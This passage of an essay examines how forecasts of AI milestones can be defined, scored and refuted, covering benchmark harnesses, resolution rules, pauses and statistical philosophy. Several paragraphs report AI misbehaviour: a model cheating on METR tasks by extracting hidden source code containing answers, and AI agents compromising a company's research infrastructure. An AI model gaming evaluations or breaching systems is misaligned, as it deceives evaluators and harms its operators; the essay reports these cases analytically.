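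There is a reasonable case for each harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI objects in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its products keep the model's reasoning, while the official harness made the model work out each game afresh after every move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The effect also appears in coding. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, cites a study in which better tools, context and feedback raised GLM-5.1's score on 100 coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% with no change to the model.

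A forecast that some model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 has either come true or not yet come true, depending on which harness counts, and few forecasters would have thought to specify one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

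GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem for METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column shows how each result compares with an invented forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours.

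| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | A forecast of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | missed |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | came true |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – | came true |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. At the 2025 rate of one doubling every 135 days, that is about 20 months of progress. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which understates the model's ability on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and dropping the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even under the standard method, the interval extends well below and well above 24 hours.

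METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to estimate the model's capabilities, but the estimate can't also serve as a test of the trend, because METR assumed the trend in making it.

### Forecasts with and without a definition

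All these forecasters at least described what they expected. The last of nine predictions in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital leads the annual report, whose authors grade their own predictions a year later. According to the report, they are meant to write each prediction with "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", but this one has only a deadline.

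The report's record shows that numerical thresholds make predictions easier to grade. One of its 2025 predictions was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents while spending on agent advertising reached $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but neither figure was established, so the report recorded a miss. It graded loosely worded predictions more leniently. A prediction that a generative AI company would be investigated for misuse in the 2024 US election received a "partial", with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." The report also broadened one forecast to "acquires or builds" and then marked it a hit. Of the ten predictions from 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partials and three as misses, which gives a score of 20% if partials count for nothing and 45% if they count for half.

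Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares Benaich's forecast with one from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026, its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's forecast specifies a level of performance, a range of work, a maximum cost and a group of judges. The experts' median is 23 years later than Benaich's date, which may reflect a different view of AI progress or simply a stricter definition. We can't tell which without Benaich's definition.

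Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses concrete tests instead of a panel's opinion. Its question on the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass as human in a typed conversation, score 90% on puzzles about what pronouns refer to, outscore most students on the SAT math section, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

AGI has no agreed meaning, and choosing one largely decides the date, since a strict definition gives a late date and a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here. Lee argues that leaving the term undefined might therefore be more honest, but the disagreement is a reason to give a separate date for each of two or three definitions. Lee also suggests that the line is closer to a slogan for the report's tenth anniversary than to a serious measurement. That seems fair, but then nobody should count it as a hit or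 a miss.

Lee expects forecasts of a specific indicator to be easier to check. The same panel's experts predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and in early May METR got a clear result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. But seven weeks later METR published its three incompatible figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a well-defined indicator can become ambiguous when models behave in ways its designers didn't plan for.

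### What a resolution rule must contain

A resolution rule states in advance how people will decide whether a forecast came true. Amodei's forecast could have had one like this:

> In September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines that employees merge into Anthropic's shared code. A line counts as AI-written if no person changed it before the merge. Anthropic will publish the figure by the end of the year, and if it doesn't, the forecast counts as missed. A named outsider will settle disputes.

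The rule fixes what to count, the threshold, the period, and the treatment of mixed cases. It also specifies the evidence, the judge, and what happens if the evidence never appears. The last provision matters because, if missing evidence voided the forecast, a company could avoid a recorded miss by not publishing a disappointing number.

A forecast about a test score should also name the version of the test, the harness, any limit on spending, and how cheating will be treated. If the result comes with a margin of error, as METR's does, the forecast must state whether the central estimate or the whole interval has to pass the threshold. A forecast of an AI research intern should give the share of tasks the system must finish and how much help people may provide. No rule will cover every case, which is why the forecast should name a judge.

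### When a precise rule measures the wrong thing

A clear rule for judging a forecast can still test something other than what the forecaster meant. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger would have counted the forecast as a success if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and as a failure if their numbers kept growing. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, so the site counted it as a miss. That verdict may well be right, but the number of radiologists doesn't establish it, because Hinton's claim was about how well software would perform. Hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read scans better, for instance because cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them.

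The 90% forecast has the same weakness, because a forecaster could be right about lines of code and still be badly wrong about automation. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it wrote that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It did expect people to keep one advantage over AI, learning a game in fewer actions. By September, Astra was using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Anyone who had defined AGI as human-level play on ARC-AGI-3 would have had to announce its arrival that month. ARC Prize declined to do so because the games are narrow and have fixed rules and goals.

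A rule can also remain unmet after the capability it stands for has arrived. An AI system could do most office work while the Metaculus question stayed open because nobody had tested the system on *Montezuma's Revenge* within the permitted hours. One safeguard is to publish separate probabilities for the rule and the capability. If a forecaster gives 60% to the rule and 30% to the capability, readers know beforehand that meeting the rule would be far from proof that the capability had arrived.

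### Systems that stay inside companies

A milestone may also arrive without the public knowing. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, allowed for this in his test of Anthropic's forecast, noting that a public verdict could be delayed if companies didn't release their most powerful systems quickly.

If the public learns of a milestone only after a delay of length d, then seeing no public sign of it by time t shows only that it had not arrived by t − d. The probability of seeing nothing is S(t − d), which is higher than S(t), so the silence is weaker evidence against the forecast. The invented forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival in 2027 and had S at 0.75 when that year began. Suppose arrival is equally likely at any point in the year and companies keep such systems secret for six months. The chance of having seen nothing by the end of 2027 is then 0.625 instead of 0.50. If nothing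 has been seen by then, there is a 20% chance (0.125/0.625) under the forecast that the milestone has already arrived.

Outside evaluators can shorten the delay between a company building a system and outsiders verifying it, but they depend on the company for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Their review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR said OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It also said the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. A resolution rule should therefore state whether the deadline applies to the date a company builds the system or the date outsiders can verify it.

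### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many forecasters give dates that hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Such a forecast is a conditional probability, so if someone does slow AI down, whether the milestone arrives by the predicted date neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

A forecaster can still be wrong about the world as a whole. Suppose someone gives 60% to arrival by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one, and thinks it 70% likely that there won't be. Their overall forecast is

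0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

If governments or companies do slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive, the 60% is void, but readers can still score the 48%, the 20%, and the 70% for the condition itself. A forecaster who publishes only the conditional figure leaves readers nothing to score in that case, and if the condition is likely to fail, readers learn very little from it about what will happen.

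The condition needs a resolution rule as much as the milestone does, as events at OpenAI in 2026 show. On 20 July the company found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training runs it analysed fell by another 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed.

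This was a deliberate slowdown for Astra, but it is hard to say whether it was one for OpenAI's research as a whole. The July shutdown cut computing power sharply, while the August restrictions mostly redirected it. A two-week pause is too short to justify voiding a 2028 forecast. A better rule would extend the deadline by the length of any short pause, and void the forecast only if leading companies stopped training their most capable models for, say, six months.

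### When progress causes the pause

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event is observed, as when a patient in a medical trial moves abroad. They usually use the data up to that point and draw no conclusion about what happened afterwards. If a pause begins at time c, a forecast is scored only on S(c), the probability it gave to the milestone not arriving by then.

Forecasters can leave a pause in AI development out of their count of years without the milestone if its cause has nothing to do with how close the milestone was, such as an earthquake that destroyed the chip factories. A pause that companies begin because their models have become dangerous is more likely when AI is advancing fast, so it is evidence of fast progress. Leaving it out ignores that evidence, and counting it as an ordinary year without the milestone can make fast progress seem less likely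 when it should seem more likely.

Take models A and B again, and suppose they are equally likely at the start of 2027. If development continues, A gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of the year, and B gives 10%. Suppose all leading companies stop work in January and the year ends without the milestone. Under both models, the chance that an outside disaster would force such a stop was 5%. Suppose the chance of a stop because of dangerous capabilities was 40% under A and 5% under B.

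| How the forecaster treats the year | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary year without arrival | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 36% |
| As cut short by an outside disaster | 0.05/0.05 = 1 | 50% |
| As cut short by dangerous capabilities | 0.40/0.05 = 8 | 89% |

If dangerous capabilities did cause the pause, 89% is the right answer. Someone who noted only that the milestone had not arrived would have moved to 36% and concluded that AI was further off, even though the milestone was missed because AI was close.

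Believers in short timelines could abuse this argument by treating every pause as proof that they were right. But by conservation of expected evidence, if a pause would raise the credence in A to 89%, a January without a pause must lower it, in this case to 39%. If 2027 then also ends without the milestone, the credence falls to 26%.

The pauses of 2026 were responses to progress. OpenAI acted because of what its agents had done and what Astra might be able to do. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily because faster progress was creating new dangers. If companies do as he asks, many conditional forecasts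 will become void because progress was fast.

A likelihood ratio of 8 would still be far too high for these events. Skill at breaking into computers differs from the ability to run a research programme, and someone with a long timeline for automated research might still have expected such hacking skill by 2026. Weak security can also allow a moderately capable agent to cause a serious incident. The pauses are better evidence about forecasts of cyber capabilities than about forecasts of automated research.

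## What it takes to refute a probability statement

Suppose everyone agrees that a milestone has not arrived and that no pause delayed it. A forecaster who gave it a 90% chance can still say, correctly, that the other 10% happened, and could say the same about the other 1% after a miss at 99%. If that answer is always good enough, no missed date can refute a probabilistic forecast.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper held that a theory belongs to science only if some observation could contradict it. But physicists rely on many theories about probabilities, and Popper admitted that no finite number of observations could contradict these. A fair coin has some chance of landing heads a thousand times in a row, so even that run wouldn't contradict the theory that the coin is fair, though we would stop believing it much sooner. Popper conceded that this problem looked fatal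 to his account of science.

Popper proposed that scientists adopt a rule of treating extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory forbade them. He thought they needed it because chance could otherwise explain anything, even gravity. If particles moved at random and the universe lasted long enough, there would almost certainly be a period in which they all happened to move as the law of gravity requires. Under this rule, scientists may not explain a regular, repeatable effect as a run of accidents.

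An event can refute a timeline in two senses. In strict refutation, the timeline gave the event a probability of zero. In practical refutation, it gave the event a probability at or below a threshold fixed in advance.

A probability statement is strictly refuted when something it gave zero probability happens, and people sometimes assign zero without meaning to. Someone who spreads all their probability evenly over the next twenty years has given zero to every later date. Anthropic's statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", taken literally, gives zero probability to arrival after January 2029.

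Popper's practical rule is hard to apply to a single missed date. He wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science" (quoted on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog in *Comment on Falsification*, 2012). If the gas in a container briefly gathered at one end, a physicist couldn't make it happen again, so could never rule out a mistake in the observation. A deadline also passes only once. The rule applies better to a recurring shortfall, such as AI systems doing worse than a model predicted at one check after another. A forecaster who attributed every shortfall to bad luck would be breaking the rule, even if no single shortfall was very improbable.

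### Cournot's principle

An older tradition allows a single event to count against a probability statement. Cournot's principle holds that an event of small or zero probability, if singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot’s Principle to Market Efficiency*, traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli, whose 1713 book treated a very high probability as "moral certainty". In 1843 the mathematician Augustin Cournot went further, arguing that probability theory is informative about the world only because it rules such events out. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but the chance is so small that he called it physically impossible. Bruno (2024), in *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability*, states the principle in terms of likely events instead, saying that an event with a probability close to 1 will almost certainly occur in a single trial.

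Supporters of treating very improbable events as practically impossible had much smaller probabilities in mind than anyone can use for AI timelines. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000. The mathematician Émile Borel later proposed one in a million for human affairs and one in 10^50 for the cosmos. If a forecast has a constant hazard rate and a median of twenty years, we would have to wait 266 years without the milestone to reach Buffon's threshold and 399 years to reach Borel's threshold for human affairs.

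A threshold of 5% gives an answer sooner, but events with a 5% chance happen all the time, so we can't say they won't happen, as Cournot said of the cone. At this level the principle becomes a convention about when to stop relying on a forecast, and it will reject one in twenty forecasts whose probabilities were exactly right. Under this convention, a miss also refutes a forecaster who said 95% but not one who said 94%, though they hardly disagree.

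Maurice Fréchet, who named the principle in 1949, distinguished this strong form, about a single trial, from a weak form, which says only that improbable events happen rarely over many trials. The weak form is true of 5% events, but applying it requires many forecasts. Judging a single timeline means using the strong form at a threshold where it isn't literally true. That may be acceptable for deciding which forecast to plan around, but is a poor basis for saying a forecaster has been proved wrong.

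### Why the event must come first

An outcome can be improbable under a hypothesis without being evidence against it. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the chance of getting exactly 500,000 heads is about 0.08%, far below 5%. But every other number of heads is even less likely, so it would be absurd to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair because of that result.

The same is true of dates. If a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over twenty years, each day has a chance of one in 7,305. Whichever day the milestone arrives, a critic can say that the forecaster thought it almost impossible for that day. A critic who searches through the forecaster's other predictions is also likely to find an event that happened despite being given a low probability. Given twenty unrelated events with a 5% chance each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen.

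Cournot's principle avoids this by requiring someone to name the event beforehand. In *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971), the philosopher Donald Gillies added a condition on which events may be named. The results that would falsify the hypothesis must have a low total probability, and each must also be much less probable than the most probable result. This rules out an even split of heads and tails, which is the most probable result. Counts more than 1,500 away from 500,000 meet both requirements, because together they have a probability of about 0.3% and each is at most about one-ninetieth as likely as an even split.

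For a timeline, this rules out using an event such as "arrival on 4 May 2031" to falsify the forecast. "No arrival by the end of 2035" is a better choice if the forecaster thought the milestone would probably come much earlier.

### The refutation date

Let α be the threshold. The refutation date is the first date at which the survival function has fallen to α or below:

refutation date = the first t for which S(t) ≤ α

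With the refutation threshold α set at 5%, a forecast of 95% within four years is refuted if the milestone hasn't arrived after four years. If the hazard rate is constant, S(t) halves with each median waiting time that passes, so it reaches 5% after log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3, medians. Refuting a constant-hazard forecast with a median of twenty years therefore takes about 86 years without the milestone. A forecast that gives 15% to "never" can't be refuted at this threshold by waiting alone, because its survival function can't fall below 15%.

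Long forecasts can similarly be refuted if the milestone arrives too soon. The last column of this table gives the time by which the forecast's total probability of arrival reaches 5%. If the milestone arrives within that time, the forecast is refuted.

| Forecast | Non-arrival refutes it after | Arrival refutes it if within |
|---|---|---|
| 95% within four years, spread evenly | 4 years | 2.5 months |
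| Constant hazard, median two years | 8.6 years | 1.8 months |
| Constant hazard, median twenty years | 86 years | 18 months |
| 15% never, otherwise constant hazard, median twenty years | no date | 16 months |
| 97% never | no date | any length of time |

The first two forecasts both have a median of about two years, but one is open to refutation for twice as long as the other before the question closes. A reader who knows only the median can't tell how long the milestone could fail to arrive without refuting the forecast.

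Refutation dates also depend on details that forecasters often leave out. The invented forecast from the start of 2025 gave 15% to "later or never" after 2034. Unless the forecaster says how that 15% is spread over later years and "never", nobody can work out a refutation date at a 5% threshold. A 20% threshold gives a date in the middle of 2032, but it would also reject one correct forecast in five.

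In February 2026, Dario Amodei first put his ten-year forecast at 90% and a little later at 95%. Non-arrival by February 2036 would refute the forecast at 95% but not at 90%.

The refutation date can be understood as the result of a bet. Each year, someone stakes all their money on the milestone not arriving, at odds the forecaster considers fair. Under the invented forecast, one dollar becomes $1.11 if 2025 passes without the milestone, $1.33 after 2026 and $2 after 2027. In general, it becomes 1/S(t) dollars, so it reaches $20 when S(t) falls to 5%. If the milestone arrives first, the bettor loses everything. According to Shafer's betting version of Cournot's principle, a strategy that never risks more than its original stake will not multiply that stake by a large factor. If the forecast is right, such a strategy has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty.

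People who test a forecast by betting can look at the first results before deciding whether and how to collect more, provided they risk no more than they originally committed. Tests based on the usual form of Cournot's principle don't allow this, as Shafer (2023) explains in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*. A bettor holding $2 at the end of 2027, for example, could move it to a bet on AI companies' revenue, again at the forecaster's odds, and count the winnings from both bets.

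### Refutation by early arrival

Someone who assumes a constant hazard rate and a twenty-year median gives the milestone only a 5% chance of arriving within eighteen months. If it did arrive by then, anyone who would reject a short timeline after a miss that had a 5% chance under it should reject this long timeline too.

Several published forecasts are easier to refute in one direction than in the other. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would believe by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050. If we spread the difference evenly over those twenty years, the cumulative probability reaches 5% in 2034. Arrival before then would refute the forecast at the 5% level. Non-arrival could not refute it at that level this century, because the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that Bostrom would still not believe AGI exists by 2100.

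No missed date could refute Timothy B. Lee's forecast for self-sufficient AI at a 5% threshold, because he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never arrive. But he also gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, so its arrival in that time would refute his forecast at a 10% threshold. A reader who looked only for missed deadlines would overlook this risk.

Ryan Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, and he read Anthropic's forecast as about 50%. If a forecast is refuted only when something happens that it gave less than a 5% chance, neither forecast would be refuted, whether or not powerful AI arrives by then.

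The constant hazard is a problem for the claim about eighteen months. Someone who gives the milestone a 3.4% chance every year thinks it more likely to arrive in the next eighteen months than in any later eighteen-month period, because it might arrive before the later period begins. Under Gillies's second condition, arrival in the next eighteen months therefore can't be a falsifying event. The superforecasters' timeline doesn't have this problem, because the superforecasters thought arrival before 2030 much less likely than arrival in the two decades after.

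The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson would instead choose an event that has a low probability if the hypothesis is true and the highest possible probability if it is false. By that standard, arrival within eighteen months is a good test of the constant-hazard forecast, because people with short timelines think it quite likely. Falsificationists such as Gillies, who criticised their theory at length, object that it works only if one first limits the alternatives artificially. I find this objection weaker here than in general, because people actually hold both shorter and longer timelines.

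No single event is a good test against both longer and shorter timelines, because a longer timeline makes a long absence more likely and a shorter one makes early arrival more likely. A tester who wants to check for both, with a 5% total chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast, could allow 2.5% for each. The tester would then reject the twenty-year forecast if the milestone arrived within nine months or had not arrived after 106 years.

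### A 90% forecast that fails

A harder case is a forecast that gave a 90% chance of arrival by a date that has now passed. The forecast gave a miss a 10% chance, so the miss refutes it if the threshold for refutation is 10% but not if it is 5%. People disagree about whether to use a threshold at all.

Many Bayesians would say that no hypothesis is refuted until there is a better rival. The statistician Mark Schervish wrote that tests without a rival "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". After a hundred heads, we stop believing that a coin is fair because a two-headed coin would explain them. But we don't doubt that a lottery was honest just because someone won it, even though that person's chance of winning was far smaller than 5%. On this view, evidence counts against a model only through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under that model and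 under a rival. Someone who was nearly sure of the model behind the 90% forecast therefore has good reason to keep using it after the miss.

The reply works as long as the true explanation is among the models being compared. Suppose one model gave arrival a 90% chance, its only rival gave it 95%, and someone starts with even odds between them. The miss had a 10% chance under the first model and 5% under the second, so credence in the first rises to 67% even though its forecast has just failed.

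That is the main complaint in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi. They use Bayesian methods, but they deny that learning consists of shifting probability among a fixed set of models. In their field every model is false, so updating can only move belief towards the least bad model in the set, which may still be far from the truth. Adding "none of the above" to the set doesn't solve this, because nobody can say how probable the data are under an explanation nobody has thought of.

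They propose to check each model directly against the data. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many sets of data and looks at whether the real data resemble them. If T is some measurable feature of the data, one can calculate how often the simulations produce a more extreme value than the real one:

Pr(T(simulated data) > T(real data))

A very low figure means that the model rarely produces data like those that the analyst has observed. No second model enters the calculation.

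Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's work on American elections. He and a colleague wanted to know what happens when states redraw their electoral districts. They began with the usual model, which assumed that redrawing shifts one party's advantage by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model didn't fit, because the earlier advantage predicted the later one much less well in states that had redrawn their districts. They then built a new model, which showed that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had held it. They had rejected the first model before they had a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi argue that physicists were in a similar position around 1900, when it was clear that Newtonian physics had problems but relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

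The simplest check of the failed 90% forecast isn't alarming. If we simulate the forecast ten thousand times, the milestone is still absent by the deadline in about a thousand runs. But a model checker would also examine what happens in those thousand runs.

Amodei's 90% shows why this helps. He split the other 10% about equally between upheavals, such as a war, and a failure of training to carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check. If 2036 comes without powerful AI and there has been no upheaval, he gave that outcome only about a 5% chance. If AI has also learned to do the hard-to-check tasks, he gave it almost none. A miss alone would not be enough to reject his model, but a miss for neither of the reasons he named ten years in advance would be.

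Defenders of this approach acknowledge its limits. Gelman and Shalizi warn that figures like the one in the formula above can greatly overstate the evidence against a hypothesis, and they want to use them more to find where a model fails than to accept or reject it. Gelman also considers his own philosophy underdeveloped, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a set of comments on Mayo's book. A forecaster who has rejected a model still has to give people a number, and until there is a new model, they could use a cruder estimate, such as Davidson's, which is based on the record of other technologies.

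A Bayesian can still accept a form of strict refutation. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, but holds that a probabilistic theory is falsified if an event to which it gave a probability of one does not happen. For a theory about coin tosses, such events concern infinite sequences of tosses. A careful timeline for one milestone gives no date a probability of one, so a missed date cannot refute it in this way.

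### Severe tests

Mayo (2006) counts a test as severe only if the claim being tested would probably have failed had it been false. She complains that Popper's followers never made this requirement precise, even after statisticians had learned to calculate the error rates of tests.

If the claim that the 90% forecast was too high were false, the milestone would have had at least a 90% chance of arriving. It didn't arrive, so the claim has passed a test with a severity of 0.9. Critics usually want to make a stronger claim, such as that the chance was below 50%. The severity for that claim is only 0.5, because a milestone with an even chance fails to arrive half the time, and for the claim that the chance was below 10%, it is 0.1. One miss is therefore decent evidence that the forecaster was overconfident, but very poor evidence that the milestone was never likely.

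The same standard applies to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic gave powerful AI a 1% chance of arriving by early 2027, and it doesn't arrive. That outcome would have had a 50% probability if the true chance of arrival were 50%, and a 94% probability if it were Greenblatt's 6%. The sceptic was right to expect non-arrival but has not passed a severe test. An intermediate milestone that short timelines require would provide one. Even then, passing tests doesn't always show knowledge, since the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a broad class of them.

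### What a refutation entitles us to conclude

A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and a median wait of twenty years can update correctly after 86 years without the milestone and still give a median of twenty more years. If those 86 years count as a practical refutation, the forecaster should drop the old hazard rate and build a new distribution instead of making that update. After a strict refutation, the forecaster has to build a new distribution, because updating the old one would require dividing by zero.

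Refuting a distribution may not refute the model behind it. A forecaster may have assigned zero probability after year twenty only to keep the distribution's shape simple, in which case they can add a tail and keep the reasoning. If non-arrival refutes a forecast of 95% within four years, the next step is to check the forecast's inputs. Computing power may have grown more slowly than the model assumed. If computing power and AI systems' test scores both rose on schedule, the mistake is probably in the inference from high scores to the milestone, and moving the date back by a few years won't fix it.

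A refuted probability statement is not enough to condemn the forecaster. If a hundred people each correctly give a different milestone a 95% chance, about five of those milestones will not arrive, so a practical refutation is compatible with excellent judgement. A strict refutation is harder to excuse because the forecaster claimed a certainty that nobody could have had, though carelessly entering a zero in a spreadsheet is a smaller fault than publicly guaranteeing an outcome.

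The continued absence of a milestone can make it less probable that the milestone will ever come, but can't refute the claim that it will. Its arrival, however, strictly refutes anyone who said AI would never reach it and gave that outcome zero probability.

### Forecasts that non-arrival can't refute

An unfalsifiable timeline can still be true, though critics sometimes treat unfalsifiability as a reason to think it false. For example, the claim "AI will one day automate all AI research" sets no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it, but it would be proved true if that happened. The same event would refute the opposite claim, "AI will never automate all AI research", which no amount of waiting could prove. By Popper's standard the second claim is more scientific, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

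The forecast with 15% on "never" and a twenty-year median can still help a government decide how soon to prepare, even though non-arrival can never refute it. Gelman and Shalizi note that Popper allowed that theories outside science could have other virtues. Non-arrival can also count as evidence against the forecast, and arrival within sixteen months would refute it. A forecaster could give it a refutation date by cutting the 15% to 4%, but if they really believe 15%, they would be misreporting what they think to make the forecast easier to test.

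A confident prediction deserves more suspicion when no outcome would count against it. Some people who expect a sudden leap in AI say that the end point is easier to predict than the path to it. This can be true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. However, the prediction about the atom is easy to refute. At a threshold of 5%, its refutation date comes after four minutes and nineteen seconds, because an atom with that half-life has only a 5% chance of lasting longer.

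Someone may be 95% sure that a milestone is coming soon but unable to name any date or earlier observation that would make them less sure. By conservation of expected evidence, if no observation could lower their confidence, none can have raised it. Their 95% must rest entirely on an argument, so a critic should examine that argument instead of waiting for a date to pass.

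## What the record of many forecasts shows

Someone who gives twenty milestones a 90% chance each should expect to miss about two of them. If the events are independent and the 90% figures are right, the chance of five or more misses is only 4%. Five misses in twenty would therefore refute the set of forecasts at a 5% threshold, although a single missed 90% forecast refutes nothing. This inference needs only the weak form of Cournot's principle.

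### Calibration and scores

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all milestones arrive on time, someone who says 50% for every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will arrive on time. Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

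The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In bits, it is

log score = log₂(1 / probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better under both rules.

| Forecast of arrival | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
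|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | missed | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 90% | missed | 0.81 | 3.3 bits |
| 90% | arrived | 0.01 | 0.15 bits |
| 99% | missed | 0.98 | 6.6 bits |
| 100% | missed | 1 | infinite |

A missed 90% forecast receives about three times the penalty of a missed 50% forecast under both the Brier and log scores. The two scores differ more near certainty. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% before a miss adds little to the Brier penalty but doubles the log penalty. A forecaster who claimed certainty and missed receives an infinite log penalty that no later forecasts can offset, which is equivalent to strict refutation.

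The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. When 2027 passes without the milestone, model A, which assigned it a 50% chance, scores 1 bit, and model B, which assigned it 10%, scores 0.15 bits. The difference of 0.85 bits corresponds to a 1.8-fold fall in the odds of A relative to B.

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound decisive. Always saying 50% also gives a score of 0.25.

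Scoring against a single deadline can still be harsh. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the example of an event that was forecast as likely by 7 July but happened on 14 July. The forecast gets the same bad score as if the event had never happened. A full distribution solves this, because one can score the probability of arrival by each date and average the scores, so the forecast scores badly only for the week between the two dates.

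### Testing two surveys of AI researchers

Zhang and colleagues used such distributions to test a set of AI forecasts at once. A 2016 survey had asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach milestones such as beating the best poker players or writing a bestselling novel. In late 2019, Zhang's team asked a similar group many of the same questions and used the answers of 296 people. Each person gave three points on a timeline for each milestone they considered. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then combined the curves for each milestone into one.

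Each combined curve gave the probability that its milestone would arrive by 1 January 2022. A computer simulation used those probabilities to select at random which milestones arrived, then counted them. Repeating this 10,000 times showed how many arrivals the forecasts implied and how much that number could vary by chance.

| Survey | Milestones expected by January 2022 | 95% range | Milestones reached |
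|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Both results fall within the range, so the team found no significant difference between forecast and outcome. The reported p-values, 0.95 and 0.84, are the share of simulated runs with at least as many arrivals as occurred, which would be tiny if the forecasts had been much too late. The suspicion here is that they were too early, so the relevant figure is the share of runs with as few arrivals as occurred, or fewer. For the 2016 survey, fewer than two milestones arrived in just under 5% of runs, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that two or fewer arrived in about 16%, which makes the actual count of two low but not unusual.

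This test is also fairly easy to pass. It would have rejected the 2016 forecasts as too fast, at the 5% level, only if the count had been zero or one. If every chance the researchers gave had been twice too high, the count would have been that low only about 40% of the time, so the test would probably have missed the error.

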